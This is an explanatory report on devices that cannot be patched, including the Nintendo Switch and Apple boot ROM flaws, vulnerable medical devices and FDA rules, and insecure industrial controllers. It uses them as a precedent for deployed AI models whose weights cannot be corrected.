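# Unpatchable embedded devices as a precedent for AI models that cannot be updated

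## What makes a device or an AI model unpatchable?

An unpatchable device is one in use with a flaw that nobody can remove without replacing hardware. The flaw is usually in the firmware, the software stored inside a device that runs its hardware. Removing it would take a patch, a change to that software, but the owner can't get one, either because the faulty code sits in memory that nobody can rewrite or because the maker has stopped work on the product. Many medical devices, industrial controllers and household gadgets are in this state. Makers are now building AI models into products under similar conditions, so the history of the older devices may be some guide to what happens next.

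The Nintendo Switch, a games console, is a clear example of the technical kind. In April 2018 Katherine Temkin, a hardware researcher with the hacking group ReSwitched, disclosed a flaw in the Tegra X1, the console's Nvidia chip. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018) located the flaw in the chip's boot ROM, the read-only memory holding the first code that runs at power-on. Anyone who put the console into its USB recovery mode could exploit the flaw to run software Nintendo hadn't approved. According to TechCrunch, a second group, fail0verflow, had found the same flaw independently and mentioned it publicly that January. Nintendo had shipped about 15 million consoles by then, all of them vulnerable, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*. The flaw also affected Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's Shield media box,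 which use the same chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018).

Any computer needs some code to start from. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a typical arrangement. The processor first runs a small program that the factory writes into the chip during fabrication, and it runs this program without checking it. The program contains a public key, a number it uses to check whether Apple has signed the next program, the bootloader. If the signature is valid, the bootloader runs and checks the core of the operating system in the same way.

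Engineers call that first stage the root of trust, and they make it unchangeable on purpose. An intruder who could rewrite it could delete the signature check, which would make every later check useless. *TID-220*, published by MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps public catalogues of security weaknesses, describes what happens when the first stage itself contains a mistake. Because that stage can't be changed, it can't receive new code or new keys, and owners may have to replace their devices with corrected ones.

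The factory can make minor corrections, called ipatches, to the boot ROM of Nvidia's chip by setting fuses, which are tiny one-way switches on the chip. At the end of production, the manufacturer burns one more fuse, which cuts off access to the others. Security Affairs quoted Temkin as saying that nobody can therefore patch the boot ROM once a device has left the factory. The fix was minor, a limit on the length of certain USB replies, but it could only be applied to consoles still in production. Temkin proposed no solution for devices already sold, only that owners should be told of the problem so that they could move to other devices where possible. By July, Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) cited another Switch hacker, SciresM, as saying that some new units in shops already had protected chips.

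### The steps of a correction

The correction for the Switch failed at one step. Somebody had found the flaw, Nvidia was still in business, and a fix was easy to write. In general, a correction has to pass five steps and can fail at any of them.

1. **Someone finds the flaw and tells a party who can act on it.** Temkin did, but warned that another group appeared to have an equivalent attack and planned to sell it. Where the only people who know of a flaw are selling it, no repair begins, even on a device that would take one without difficulty.
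2. **Someone can still build a fix.** NIST, the US standards institute, points out in its guide to patching that once a vendor has ended support for a piece of software, a patch for it will never come. This is the condition "no longer supported".
3. **The fix reaches the device.** That takes an update channel, a route by which the maker can deliver and install changes. A device with no network connection, whose maker has no other way to get at it, "cannot be reached".
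4. **The device can accept the fix.** The Switch's boot ROM could not. Nor could a smart lock listed in MITRE's *CWE-1277*: attackers could steal its key by listening to its Bluetooth signal, and its firmware had no means of upgrade. Such a device "cannot be changed".
5. **The owner lets the fix run.** Installing a patch often means stopping the machine, and NIST describes managers who resist because a patch requires scheduled downtime and may cause more if something goes wrong. In the extreme case the device "cannot be taken out of service".

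A delay at one of these steps does not make a device unpatchable. Most of the obstacles in NIST's guide are delays: the vendor needs weeks or months to finish the patch, the plant has to wait for a scheduled outage, or a regulated product must be tested and certified again. Attackers can do plenty of harm in the meantime, but the device can eventually be patched. If support has ended for good or the code is fixed in silicon, the device will stay unpatched however long the owner waits.

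The last condition also differs from the other three in ruling out replacement, because the owner cannot switch the device off. If a device is only beyond reach, support or change, its owner can at least throw it away and buy another. MITRE's *CWE-1329* notes that replacement may be too expensive or disruptive, and that health care providers run some old equipment for decades. A patch may even exist for such a machine. It is then not strictly unpatchable, but until the patch is installed, it is as vulnerable to attackers as a device that is.

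When a device cannot be patched, its owner has fewer ways to respond to a software flaw. NIST sorts the responses into accepting the risk, mitigating it, transferring part of it (for instance, through insurance), and avoiding it by removing the software or retiring the machine. Only a patch, an update or an upgrade removes the flaw completely while preserving all of the device's functions. Without one, the owner can protect the device with a compensating control, such as a firewall that lets only a few other machines communicate with it.

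### MITRE's definitions

Four entries in MITRE's catalogues name these conditions. Two are in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of mistakes that designers and programmers make. CWE-1329, "Reliance on Component That is Not Updateable", applies to any product that "contains a component that cannot be updated or patched" to remove vulnerabilities or significant bugs. The entry is deliberately broad, so the component may be a chip or a software library that its volunteers no longer maintain. CWE-1277, "Firmware Not Updateable", is a narrower entry under it, for a product that "does not provide its users with the ability to update or patch its firmware". According to both entries, the weakness arises when a product's makers don't consider updates while drawing up the requirements, or leave them out to save money or ship sooner.

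The other two come from EMB3D, MITRE's catalogue of threats to embedded devices, which describes the same facts from the attacker's side. TID-210, "Device Vulnerabilities Unpatchable", covers devices that cannot update their firmware, explicitly including those past the vendor's end-of-support date. TID-220, "Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust", applies to the Switch. It covers both flaws in the unchangeable first stage and secrets leaked from it. A leak matters most when the maker has put the same secret in every unit.

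The definitions do not match the steps above perfectly. None of the four treats an owner's inability to stop the machine as a separate category. CWE-1277 describes a missing ability to update, yet its examples include network storage drives that nobody can patch because their maker chose to end support. The difference between a missing ability and ended support hardly matters to somebody securing a building full of devices, since the flaw is there either way, but it matters a good deal for deciding who could have prevented the situation. A designer can add an update mechanism, but only the company's management can keep paying engineers to write the updates.

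Even a careful designer cannot make everything patchable. MITRE recommends fuse-based corrections like Nvidia's and rates them as moderately effective, but adds that some of the code that starts the hardware or checks a patch's signature can never be patched. A patch cannot safely replace the code that decides whether the patch is genuine.

An unpatchable flaw is a large problem because devices from one maker often run similar or identical firmware. An attack that works on one unit therefore works on the whole line, as MITRE's *CAPEC-682*, an entry in its catalogue of attack methods, explains. If the product can be patched, the exposure shrinks as owners install the update, but otherwise it lasts until the last unit is discarded.

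### Apple's A12 and A13 chips

The Switch's chip was already a few years old when its flaw came out, but later designs have had similar flaws. On 18 June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published *Introducing usbliter8*, which describes a working attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips. The attack relies on a bug in a USB controller that Apple gets from Synopsys, combined with a setting in Apple's boot code that leaves memory open to the controller. Paradigm Shift found that the older A11 is not vulnerable because its USB software resets the controller after each packet of data. The A14 and later chips are safe from the attack because Apple corrected the setting. The firm advised owners of devices with A12 and A13 chips to move to newer hardware.

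*usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* (Paganini, 2026) lists the affected products as the iPhone XS, XR and 11 families, the second-generation iPhone SE, three iPad models, several Apple Watches and the HomePod mini. An earlier boot ROM flaw, called checkm8, affected the A5 to A11 chips in 2019.

Paganini judges the practical risk of the attack to be limited for most people but serious for organisations that do sensitive work on the affected phones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reported that the attacker needs the device itself, has to put it into a special recovery mode and must connect a particular microcontroller board. The phones at risk are therefore those that are stolen, seized or left unattended. Even then, the attack does not directly break the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that guards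 the phone's keys. The Tegra flaw also requires physical access, in its case to the USB port, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018), the US government's record of the flaw.

So an owner who knows a device is unpatchable knows how long a flaw will last but very little about how bad it is. The storage drives in MITRE's examples were probably worse off than any iPhone 11, because attackers were actively exploiting the drives' flaw to add devices to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

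Apple's phones also show that these conditions are separate, because one product can be patchable in one layer and unpatchable in another. Ten days before Paradigm Shift's disclosure, Apple confirmed that its next operating system would run on the iPhone 11, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Supports iPhone 11 and Newer, Says Apple* (2026). That phone, which AppleInsider dates to September 2019, therefore has a maker that still supports it and a working update channel. Almost all of its software can change, but its boot ROM cannot. The iPhone XS and XR, which use the A12 chip, have the same permanent flaw, and Apple had already left them off the list for new versions of the system the year before (Trend Micro, 2025). A phone that misses new versions may still get security fixes for its old one, so this is a step towards the end of support but doesn't prove that support has ended.

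### Weights, and models that nobody can correct

An AI model is the part of a system that turns an input, such as a picture or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer, by doing arithmetic on the input and a large store of numbers called weights. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output. The largest models have many billions of them. Programmers write firmware as instructions and can sometimes repair it by changing one of them, as with the Switch's USB reply. A model's weights are set by a computer during training, rather than written by hand. The computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time, until the outputs are close enough to what the developer wants.

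Many AI models run on a company's servers, and users reach them over the internet. An edge AI model runs on the device itself, such as a camera that recognises faces or a phone that transcribes speech offline. Its weights are stored in the device's memory or, in a hardwired model, built into the chip's circuits.

A frozen model is one whose weights do not change in use, though its maker may still be able to correct it easily. The maker of a chatbot that runs on a server, for example, controls the only copy in service and can replace its weights from one day to the next. A frozen model in a camera can also be replaced if the camera accepts updates and someone is still making them. An uncorrectable model is a frozen model that its maker cannot replace, change or withdraw once it is in use. A model can become uncorrectable in the same ways that a console or a smart lock becomes unpatchable.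 An open-weight model can also become uncorrectable in a way that has no close parallel in the Switch's case, because its developer lets anyone download the weights and cannot control the copies afterwards.

The same five steps largely apply to AI models, and if any of them fails, the old model stays in use. Someone has to notice the model's errors, which may be hard if they occur only on rare inputs. Someone must still have the data, computing power and staff to train a better version. The new weights have to reach the device, fit in its memory and run on its chip, and the owner has to accept them, perhaps after a new certification.

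AI models that cannot be corrected may follow the same pattern as unpatchable devices, in which flaws come to light after the sale, identical copies share them, and owners keep using the product for years because replacing it is expensive or awkward. One reason to expect this is that the causes look the same, including cost-cutting and the missing update channel. The main reason for doubt is that the flaws themselves may be different. The Switch's defect was one mistake in one routine, and engineers could say exactly what would fix it. If a model's faults are spread through millions of numbers, the model may be hard to correct even on a device that accepts every update, and the firmware precedent would understate the problem.

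## What happens when a medical device cannot be fixed?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. When it learns of a serious security flaw in a device already in use, it can publish a notice telling patients and hospitals what to do. Four such cases between 2015 and 2025 ended in different ways. Hospira was already withdrawing its infusion pump when the flaw became public, and Medtronic replaced its insulin pumps. Contec issued a patch that removed some of its patient monitor's functions. Abbott had a proper patch for its pacemakers, but two years later most of its implanted heart devices had not received it.

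### Two pumps and a patient monitor

Hospira's Symbiq is an infusion pump, a machine that feeds drugs into a patient's vein. The security researcher Billy Rios found that an intruder could take control of it remotely. Healthcare Packaging reported that the intruder could then give the patient too much or too little of a critical drug. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, judged in *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015) that an attacker of medium skill could do this, though it knew of no published exploit for the flaw.

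By then Hospira had stopped making the pump for unrelated reasons. According to Mintz's *Drug Pumps Are Vulnerable to Hacking, FDA Warns* (2015), the FDA had banned imports from the company's Costa Rican plant in 2012 over quality problems. In 2013 Hospira announced that it would retire the Symbiq in May 2015 and take it off the market by December. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015) came out on 31 July, a few months before the December deadline.

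For those months, the main advice to hospitals was to consider disconnecting the pumps from the network. Each pump holds a drug library, a list of drugs with their dose limits, and staff would have to update the library on every disconnected pump by hand. CISA warned that this work is laborious and prone to entry errors. A hospital that followed the advice accepted a higher risk of these errors to prevent an attack that nobody had yet seen.

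Hospira also helped customers close the ports through which the pump accepted connections. Mintz noted that the company had not disclosed how many Symbiq pumps were still in use, and other dealers were still selling them. The FDA strongly discouraged hospitals from buying pumps from these dealers. Hospira could end its own sales, but it had no way to make dealers return pumps they already owned.

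In June 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps and change their settings. A pump might then deliver too much insulin, causing low blood sugar, or stop delivering it, causing high blood sugar and a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) stated that Medtronic "cannot update" the affected pumps and recommended that patients replace them. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) counted 11 recalled models. Medtronic knew roughly how many people had the pumps, and the American Hospital Association (2019) gave the estimate as 4,000 patients in the United States.

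Medtronic provided alternative pumps. While patients waited for them, the FDA told them to keep the old pump within their control, never to share its serial number, to watch their blood glucose closely and to cancel any dose they hadn't intended. Patients had to do most of the work because a hospital firewall can't protect a device worn at home and in the street. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services*, a study of published security advisories, uses the same MiniMed 508 pump as its example of a product not designed to stay inside a protected building.

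For several models, the recall covered only units with software up to a certain version. It seems that Medtronic had fixed the flaw in later units but could not update the older ones, much as Nintendo could protect only the consoles it had not yet built.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) describes three flaws in the Contec CMS8000, a monitor that displays heartbeat, blood pressure and other vital signs. An outsider could take control of the monitor or crash it. Its software contained a backdoor, a hidden function that lets outsiders past the security controls. Once connected to the internet, the monitor began sending patient data outside the hospital. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* reports that government analysts found the backdoor and the data leak in all three firmware versions they examined. The American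 Hospital Association (2025) reported that the backdoor connected to an internet address linked to a university.

The FDA did not say how many monitors were affected. Resellers sell the CMS8000 under other names, such as the Epsimed MN-120, so a hospital may not know it owns one.

No patch existed when the FDA issued its warning in January 2025. The agency told patients and hospitals to unplug the network cable, turn off any wireless connection and use the monitor only at the bedside. It told anyone who relied on remote monitoring to stop using the monitor. In July, Contec, whose software had contained the backdoor, released a patch that removes networking from the monitor altogether, so the device cannot be reconnected by mistake. The FDA advised patients not to install the patch themselves, because the job takes specialised expertise, and told hospital staff to request it from Contec by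 email. Hospitals that had bought the monitors to watch many patients from one central station would have to replace them.

### The pacemaker update

Replacing a pacemaker requires surgery, so in 2017 the FDA was much less willing to recommend replacement for pacemakers with a security flaw than it was for Medtronic's insulin pumps two years later. St. Jude Medical, by then part of Abbott, had made the pacemakers. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017), which reproduces the FDA's notice, reports that 465,000 were implanted in the United States. ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* puts the total at three-quarters of a million.

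The security company MedSec had found that someone with commercially available equipment could send commands to the pacemaker by radio. An attacker could run down the battery or make the device pace the heart wrongly. Abbott's patch made the pacemaker require authorisation from any equipment that tried to communicate with it, and an outside security firm confirmed that the patch worked, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017).

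Patients had to visit a clinic to get the patch, which took about three minutes to install. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats per minute. St. Jude Medical estimated malfunction rates from its experience with earlier updates. The last column below applies those rates to all 465,000 American devices.

| Malfunction | Estimated rate | Expected number of devices |
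|---|---|---|
| Update stops partway and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | about 110 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

If every patient had taken the update, about 14 pacemakers might have stopped working, and as far as the FDA knew, the kind of attack it was meant to prevent had never harmed anyone. The update could still be worthwhile, because a single successful attack method could have threatened all of these patients, while a clinic can treat a failed update on the spot. But nobody could quantify the probability of an attack, and the FDA did not require everyone to have the update. It asked doctors to discuss the risks and benefits with patients at the next regular visit, taking into account the device's age and how much the patient depended on it. For patients who needed constant pacing, it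 suggested doing the update at a facility with a temporary pacemaker available. The FDA and Abbott both advised against removing the devices as a precaution.

Two years later, Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported that doctors had updated about 406,000 implanted devices worldwide, roughly 25% of those in use. These totals include defibrillators, which shock the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous and which received a similar update in 2018. Some of the other devices may have been newer ones that shipped with the corrected software, so the share still exposed to the flaw was probably smaller than 75%. Even so, many patients had a device that a three-minute procedure could have protected. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* presents a similar figure as a success. It reports that 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, and the study it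 cites observed no pacing failures.

Complications did occur in Abbott's much larger group, at a rate of 0.032%, or about 130 cases. Most of these patients felt discomfort from the backup pacing. About 16 needed further surgery, and the rate of major harms such as fainting corresponds to about one patient. Abbott was counting complications of its own product, but the results are of the same order of magnitude as the estimates it gave beforehand.

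Some of the surgery involved defibrillators with an existing hardware fault that could leave them stuck in backup mode after the update. Abbott planned new software for the clinic's programming equipment to detect the fault before the update. Other defibrillators could not take the 2018 update at all, and Menon notes that Abbott offered to switch off their radio communication. As with Contec's patch, the device keeps working but loses its connection.

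The FDA knows of no injury or death from a cyberattack in any of the cases listed in its *Cybersecurity*, nor of anyone deliberately targeting a particular device in clinical use. This is fairly good evidence that attacks are rare, but weaker evidence that none has happened, because somebody has to recognise and report an attack, and a wrong dose from a hijacked pump could look like a nurse's mistake. The reporting system has also been slow. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* describes a test in which a co-author reported a defibrillator flaw to the FDA in July 2011, and the report took nine months to appear in the agency's database.

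### Why hospitals keep old devices

Regulators and hospitals call a device "legacy" if it is still in use but can no longer be reasonably protected against current threats. Age alone does not decide this, since a twenty-year-old monitor with no network connection may be quite safe, while a much newer one may be impossible to protect if its maker has stopped issuing patches. *From Vulnerability to Violation*, an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, defines the term more narrowly as outdated hardware or software that nobody can patch and that the maker often no longer supports.

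Medical devices often stay in use for 10 to 15 years or more, well after support for their software ends, according to *Why many existing medical devices fall short* in Today's Medical Developments. Its author, Christian Espinosa, runs a security company and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the FDA's cases support the claim. The Contec monitor came on the market around 2005, as Englert notes, so the design was about twenty years old when the FDA issued its warning. Medtronic distributed the remote controls for some of its MiniMed pumps from August 1999 to July 2018, according to MedTech Dive (2019), before recalling them, also over a security weakness.

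Medical devices can outlast the support for their software because device makers buy much of it from other companies. A supplier may stop supporting an operating system or networking component after a few years, while the pump or scanner that uses it still works. In 2019 the FDA warned of 11 flaws, known as URGENT/11, in a networking component called IPnet. Its original vendor no longer supported IPnet, but some medical devices still contained it.

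Sometimes the hardware prevents a fix. Espinosa points out that a twenty-year-old device may use encryption that was the best available when it was made but is now insecure, and that its processor may not be able to run anything stronger. The maker would then have to replace the electronics. In 2021 Fresenius Kabi wrote new software for its Agilia infusion pumps but found that about 1,200 of them also needed hardware changes.

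Hospitals keep such machines running because replacing one means finding the money, retraining staff and often reorganising the work around it. Patching can also be disruptive. Espinosa describes routine patches that put critical equipment out of action for days.

Manufacturers once sent people to patch medical devices. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* examined 523 recalls that the FDA attributed to software between 2002 and 2010. Only 13 mentioned an upgrade that owners could get online, and none of those were in the most serious class of recall. For most recalls in that class, the manufacturer's staff visited the site or the owner shipped the device back. Many devices from those years would still be within the service life that Espinosa describes, or just past it.

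Regulation can also delay a patch, though it is hard to tell by how much. Morgan Lewis warns that some software changes require a new submission to the FDA, and Abbott needed the agency's approval before it could release the pacemaker update. But *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* reports that the FDA has repeatedly told makers that security updates are routine and seldom need extra review, and finds that most makers are slow with them anyway. If so, the fear of re-approval explains little of the delay in ordinary patches. It matters more for a redesign, such as a new processor or operating system, which many legacy devices would need.

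### How many hospital devices have known flaws?

Espinosa cites a report in which 53% of connected medical devices and other internet-connected equipment in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. The article attributes the figure to "a cybersecurity firm" but doesn't name the firm or describe how it counted.

Even if the count is sound, it combines medical devices with everything else on the network. HealthTech's *FDA Tightens Its Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance for Manufacturers* (2026) quotes estimates from Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share threat information. Englert estimates that medical devices make up 5% to 11% of the devices on a hospital's network, and that other smart equipment and building or plant controls make up about 30%. If the unnamed firm's sample had a similar mix, between about a seventh and a quarter of the equipment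 was medical. Much of the 53% could then be cameras and heating controls.

Academic researchers have explained their counts better, but they counted published flaws rather than vulnerable devices. In the study of devices purchased by national health services, which used US government advisories, 42% of the attacks could work remotely and 92% had low complexity. Menon collected all 18 security notices that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025 and classified 17 of them as high severity. One notice may concern 4,000 insulin pumps and another 465,000 pacemakers, so these percentages do not show how many devices in use are vulnerable.

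Menon also sees a notable rise in the number of notices over time and takes it as a sign that the threat is growing. The list only partly supports this. The FDA issued three notices in 2021, three in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in January 2025. With so few notices, the changes from year to year may depend more on which products researchers chose to examine than on the size of the threat.

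### Section 524B and the devices it leaves out

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on drugs and medical devices. The section covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit. The FDA's draft *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance* (2024), finalised the following year, counts a device with Bluetooth or even a USB port as able to connect to the internet, whether or not its maker intended it to.

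The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* sets out what a maker must show before it can sell such a device. The maker must submit a plan for finding and handling flaws after the sale, including how it will disclose them. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and it must make patches available on a regular cycle for known flaws that pose an unacceptable risk and as soon as possible for critical ones. It must also provide a software bill of materials, a list of the device's software components, so that hospitals can check whether they own an affected product when a flaw turns up in a component like IPnet. The FDA can refuse a device on security grounds alone, Morgan Lewis notes, and a maker that later fails to maintain its security processes breaks the law.

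A maker that meets these duties should not end up where Medtronic was in 2019, with pumps it cannot fix. The duties would have helped Abbott's patients less, because the law requires makers to offer patches but does not require anyone to install them.

The requirements apply to applications that makers submit on or after 29 March 2023. They do not cover devices already in use, because the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* places the duty on a "person who submits an application or submission" for a device. If the FDA authorised a pump in 2015 and the maker has not since changed it in a way that needs review, the maker has nothing to submit, and hospitals can keep using the pump for as long as they like.

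If the maker changes an older device and the change needs review, section 524B applies to the new submission. The FDA recommends full security documentation in submissions for changes such as new encryption, new connections or a new update mechanism, which are also the improvements an old device is most likely to need. Makers therefore have an incentive to leave old devices unchanged and avoid the paperwork.

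The FDA issued guidance in June 2025 on how makers should comply. Morgan Lewis criticises it for not explaining how a legacy device could ever meet the requirements. The law makes no exception for such devices, and the FDA did not promise to be lenient, so a maker that needs a new authorisation for an old design may have to rebuild it or negotiate with the agency. The criticism is fair, although the FDA's 2024 draft did ask makers to plan for the different risks of products that they no longer sell but that people still use. That is some help to owners of old devices, but only if the devices can be patched.

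Older laws may still apply to some of these products. The gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented the security of machines it sold to federally funded institutions. According to Morgan Lewis, the case relied on the FDA's long-standing quality rules and did not mention the new requirements. Such a case can penalize a manufacturer for its claims about a device, but it does not fix the device.

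The FDA replaced its guidance again in February 2026 with *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026) reported that the new edition mostly swaps references to the old quality rules for references to their replacement. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) found no new technical requirements in it, so Morgan Lewis' criticism presumably still holds. The guidance is also non-binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out, so only the requirements in the law itself have legal force. For devices already on the wards, Englert advises in HealthTech identifying the risks and including security in the plan for replacing the devices.

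## How do factories and utilities live with controllers that stay vulnerable?

Factories, power stations and waterworks also depend on old equipment with security flaws that nobody can fully fix. Unlike the medical devices in the FDA's warnings, this equipment has a record of damaging attacks. Intruders have cut off heating, stopped a turbine and forced staff to run water systems by hand.

Programmable logic controllers, or PLCs, run much of this equipment. A PLC is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and runs a program written by the plant's engineers to control valves, motors and heaters. In a waterworks, it might start a pump when the level in a tank falls too low. Operators watch the process on screens and can change settings from there. Engineers call computers that control physical equipment "operational technology".

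Plants commonly keep their controllers for 10 to 30 years. Rodda and Mavroudis explain in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) that an ordinary computer with better security can't replace a programmable logic controller (PLC), because a PLC has to survive harsh conditions, run for very long periods and respond within strict time limits.

The downtime that puts many owners off patching is especially costly in a plant. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) explains that operators must plan the shutdown, lose production while it lasts, and then test that the whole process still runs safely. Often the equipment's vendor must also approve the change. Some flaws have no patch, so shutting down the plant would not fix them.

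### Flaws that no patch removes

In January 2023 Siemens disclosed a hardware flaw in the S7-1500, one of its main lines of PLC. Siemens encrypts the controller's firmware, and at power-on a separate security chip helps produce the keys that decrypt it. *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series*, by Red Balloon Security, the company that found the flaw, explains that the secret protecting this chip is stored where an attacker can read it. Someone who has one controller can use the secret to make the chip produce keys, and can then encrypt modified firmware that more than 100 models will accept. Unlike the Switch, which had an unchangeable first stage with a mistake in it, the S7-1500 has no such stage to check a signature on the code that runs next, and a firmware update can't add one.

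Siemens plans no fix for the existing controllers and advises owners to keep them in locked cabinets. It has released new hardware versions of many models with a corrected start-up process, most recently in January 2025. It rates the flaw at 4.6 out of 10 because an attacker needs physical access. That may be a little low. Red Balloon Security points out that an attacker who has worked out the keys on one unit could load the modified firmware onto another over the network by using a second flaw that lets outsiders run code. Locked cabinets wouldn't stop an attacker from buying a unit of the same model to work out the keys. Neither company reports a real attack that used the flaw.

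Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers have a different problem, a secret key shared across the product line. A controller uses the key to recognise the Rockwell software that engineers program it with. Researchers found that they could extract the key, and anyone who has it and can reach a controller over the network can pose as an engineer's workstation and change the controller's program. Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021) rates the flaw's severity at 10 out of 10 and states that no patch can mitigate it.

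The security firm Claroty reported the flaw to Rockwell in 2019, and Rockwell disclosed it two years later, according to SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks*. In March 2026 Rockwell and CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited it, though Rockwell gave no details of the attacks. A search at the time found nearly 6,000 Rockwell devices exposed to the internet, but SecurityWeek could not tell how many of them had the flaw.

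An owner's options depend on the model. Some newer ControlLogix controllers support CIP Security, an encrypted connection that checks who is at the other end without using the built-in key. Rockwell Automation considers this a remedy if the owner sets it up properly. Two CompactLogix models need a separate device in front of them for this. For many others, the only specific advice is to turn a physical switch on the controller to "Run", which blocks changes to its program, and for one model there is no specific advice. The flaw is permanent across the whole line, but only some owners can make it nearly harmless.

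The weakness in Modbus is in its design, not in a hardware defect or a leaked key. Modbus is a 1979 protocol, a set of rules for messages between machines. It lets one machine read and write numbers in another's memory, which might represent a temperature setting or the position of a valve. It has no authentication, so the receiving machine cannot check who sent a command. A controller that carries out a command from an unknown sender is following the standard correctly, so there is no bug for a patch to remove.

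The remedy is a different protocol, and every machine that talks to the controller has to support it. Siemens's own protocol, S7, had the same weakness. Rodda and Mavroudis report that in 2014 Siemens introduced a version with encryption and authentication, which newer controllers could get through a firmware update. The older S7-300 controllers couldn't use it, and plants still run them.

In January 2024, attackers used malware called FrostyGoop to send Modbus commands to equipment at a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, that supplied more than 600 apartment buildings. According to Dragos, which sells security for industrial equipment, repairs took almost two days in sub-zero temperatures. Dragos also reported that politically motivated hackers kept targeting Modbus equipment in 2025.

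### Attacks that need no flaw

The most serious recent campaign in the United States may not have used any of these weaknesses. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and other agencies, 2026) describes attacks since at least March 2026 on Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers in water, energy and local government. The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to misconfigured controllers that were directly reachable from the internet. They copied the controllers' programs and then altered or deleted parts of them. In a few cases the attacks disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

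Rockwell confirmed in the same month that attackers were exploiting the shared key, but the agencies do not connect the two. An attacker who runs Rockwell's own software does not need to extract the key from it.

Attacks continued over the summer. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that some of the attacks led to boil-water notices and that it was uncertain who was responsible. Kovacs's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (2026) reports that in August the NSA, CISA and other agencies warned in a joint advisory of further attacks on Siemens controllers by hackers using AI.

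### The 2025 scan

Rodda and Mavroudis tried to count the controllers that a stranger can reach in this way. They used Shodan, a search engine that contacts addresses across the internet and stores whatever each device sends back. For each of 15 common industrial protocols, they wrote a query based on the port it normally uses or on identifying text in the replies. The queries found 68,243 devices, with the largest concentrations in North America and Europe. Modbus was the most common protocol.

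Only about a fifth of the Modbus devices reported their make or model, and almost none reported a firmware version. Many devices using another protocol, EtherNet/IP, did report their firmware version. The most common of these was Rockwell's MicroLogix 1400, so the two researchers manually compared its firmware versions with public lists of flaws. About 1,200 of these controllers still had a flaw that could let an attacker run code on them remotely, more than seven years after it was disclosed in January 2018. Nearly 200 lacked a July 2021 patch for a later flaw, and Rockwell was still offering the vulnerable version for download. Owners of Siemens controllers did somewhat better, but about half of the devices found were still unpatched.

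A patch exists for most of these controllers, so they are not strictly unpatchable. Rodda and Mavroudis suggest that owners don't install it because they fear the downtime, don't trust the patch, or never heard about the flaw. They didn't ask any owners, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. Some owners may not know that their controllers are online. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports that hundreds of water controllers are open to the internet and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising.

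The count could be too high because some of the devices are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Shodan recognises only the known types of decoy. It could also be too low because the queries miss controllers that use unusual ports. A bigger problem is that the scan covers only controllers exposed to the internet. Their owners haven't followed basic security advice, and may well be worse at patching than the average plant.

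### How often is there no fix?

In 2025, 26% of the advisories Dragos examined for its yearly review of industrial security offered neither a patch nor any other protection, according to the company's press release. Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of the same review, gives 25%. The share without a patch must be at least as high, because it also includes advisories that offer only a workaround. Udinmwen reports that 42% of the flaws in American water equipment found in a report by the security firm Securin have no fix.

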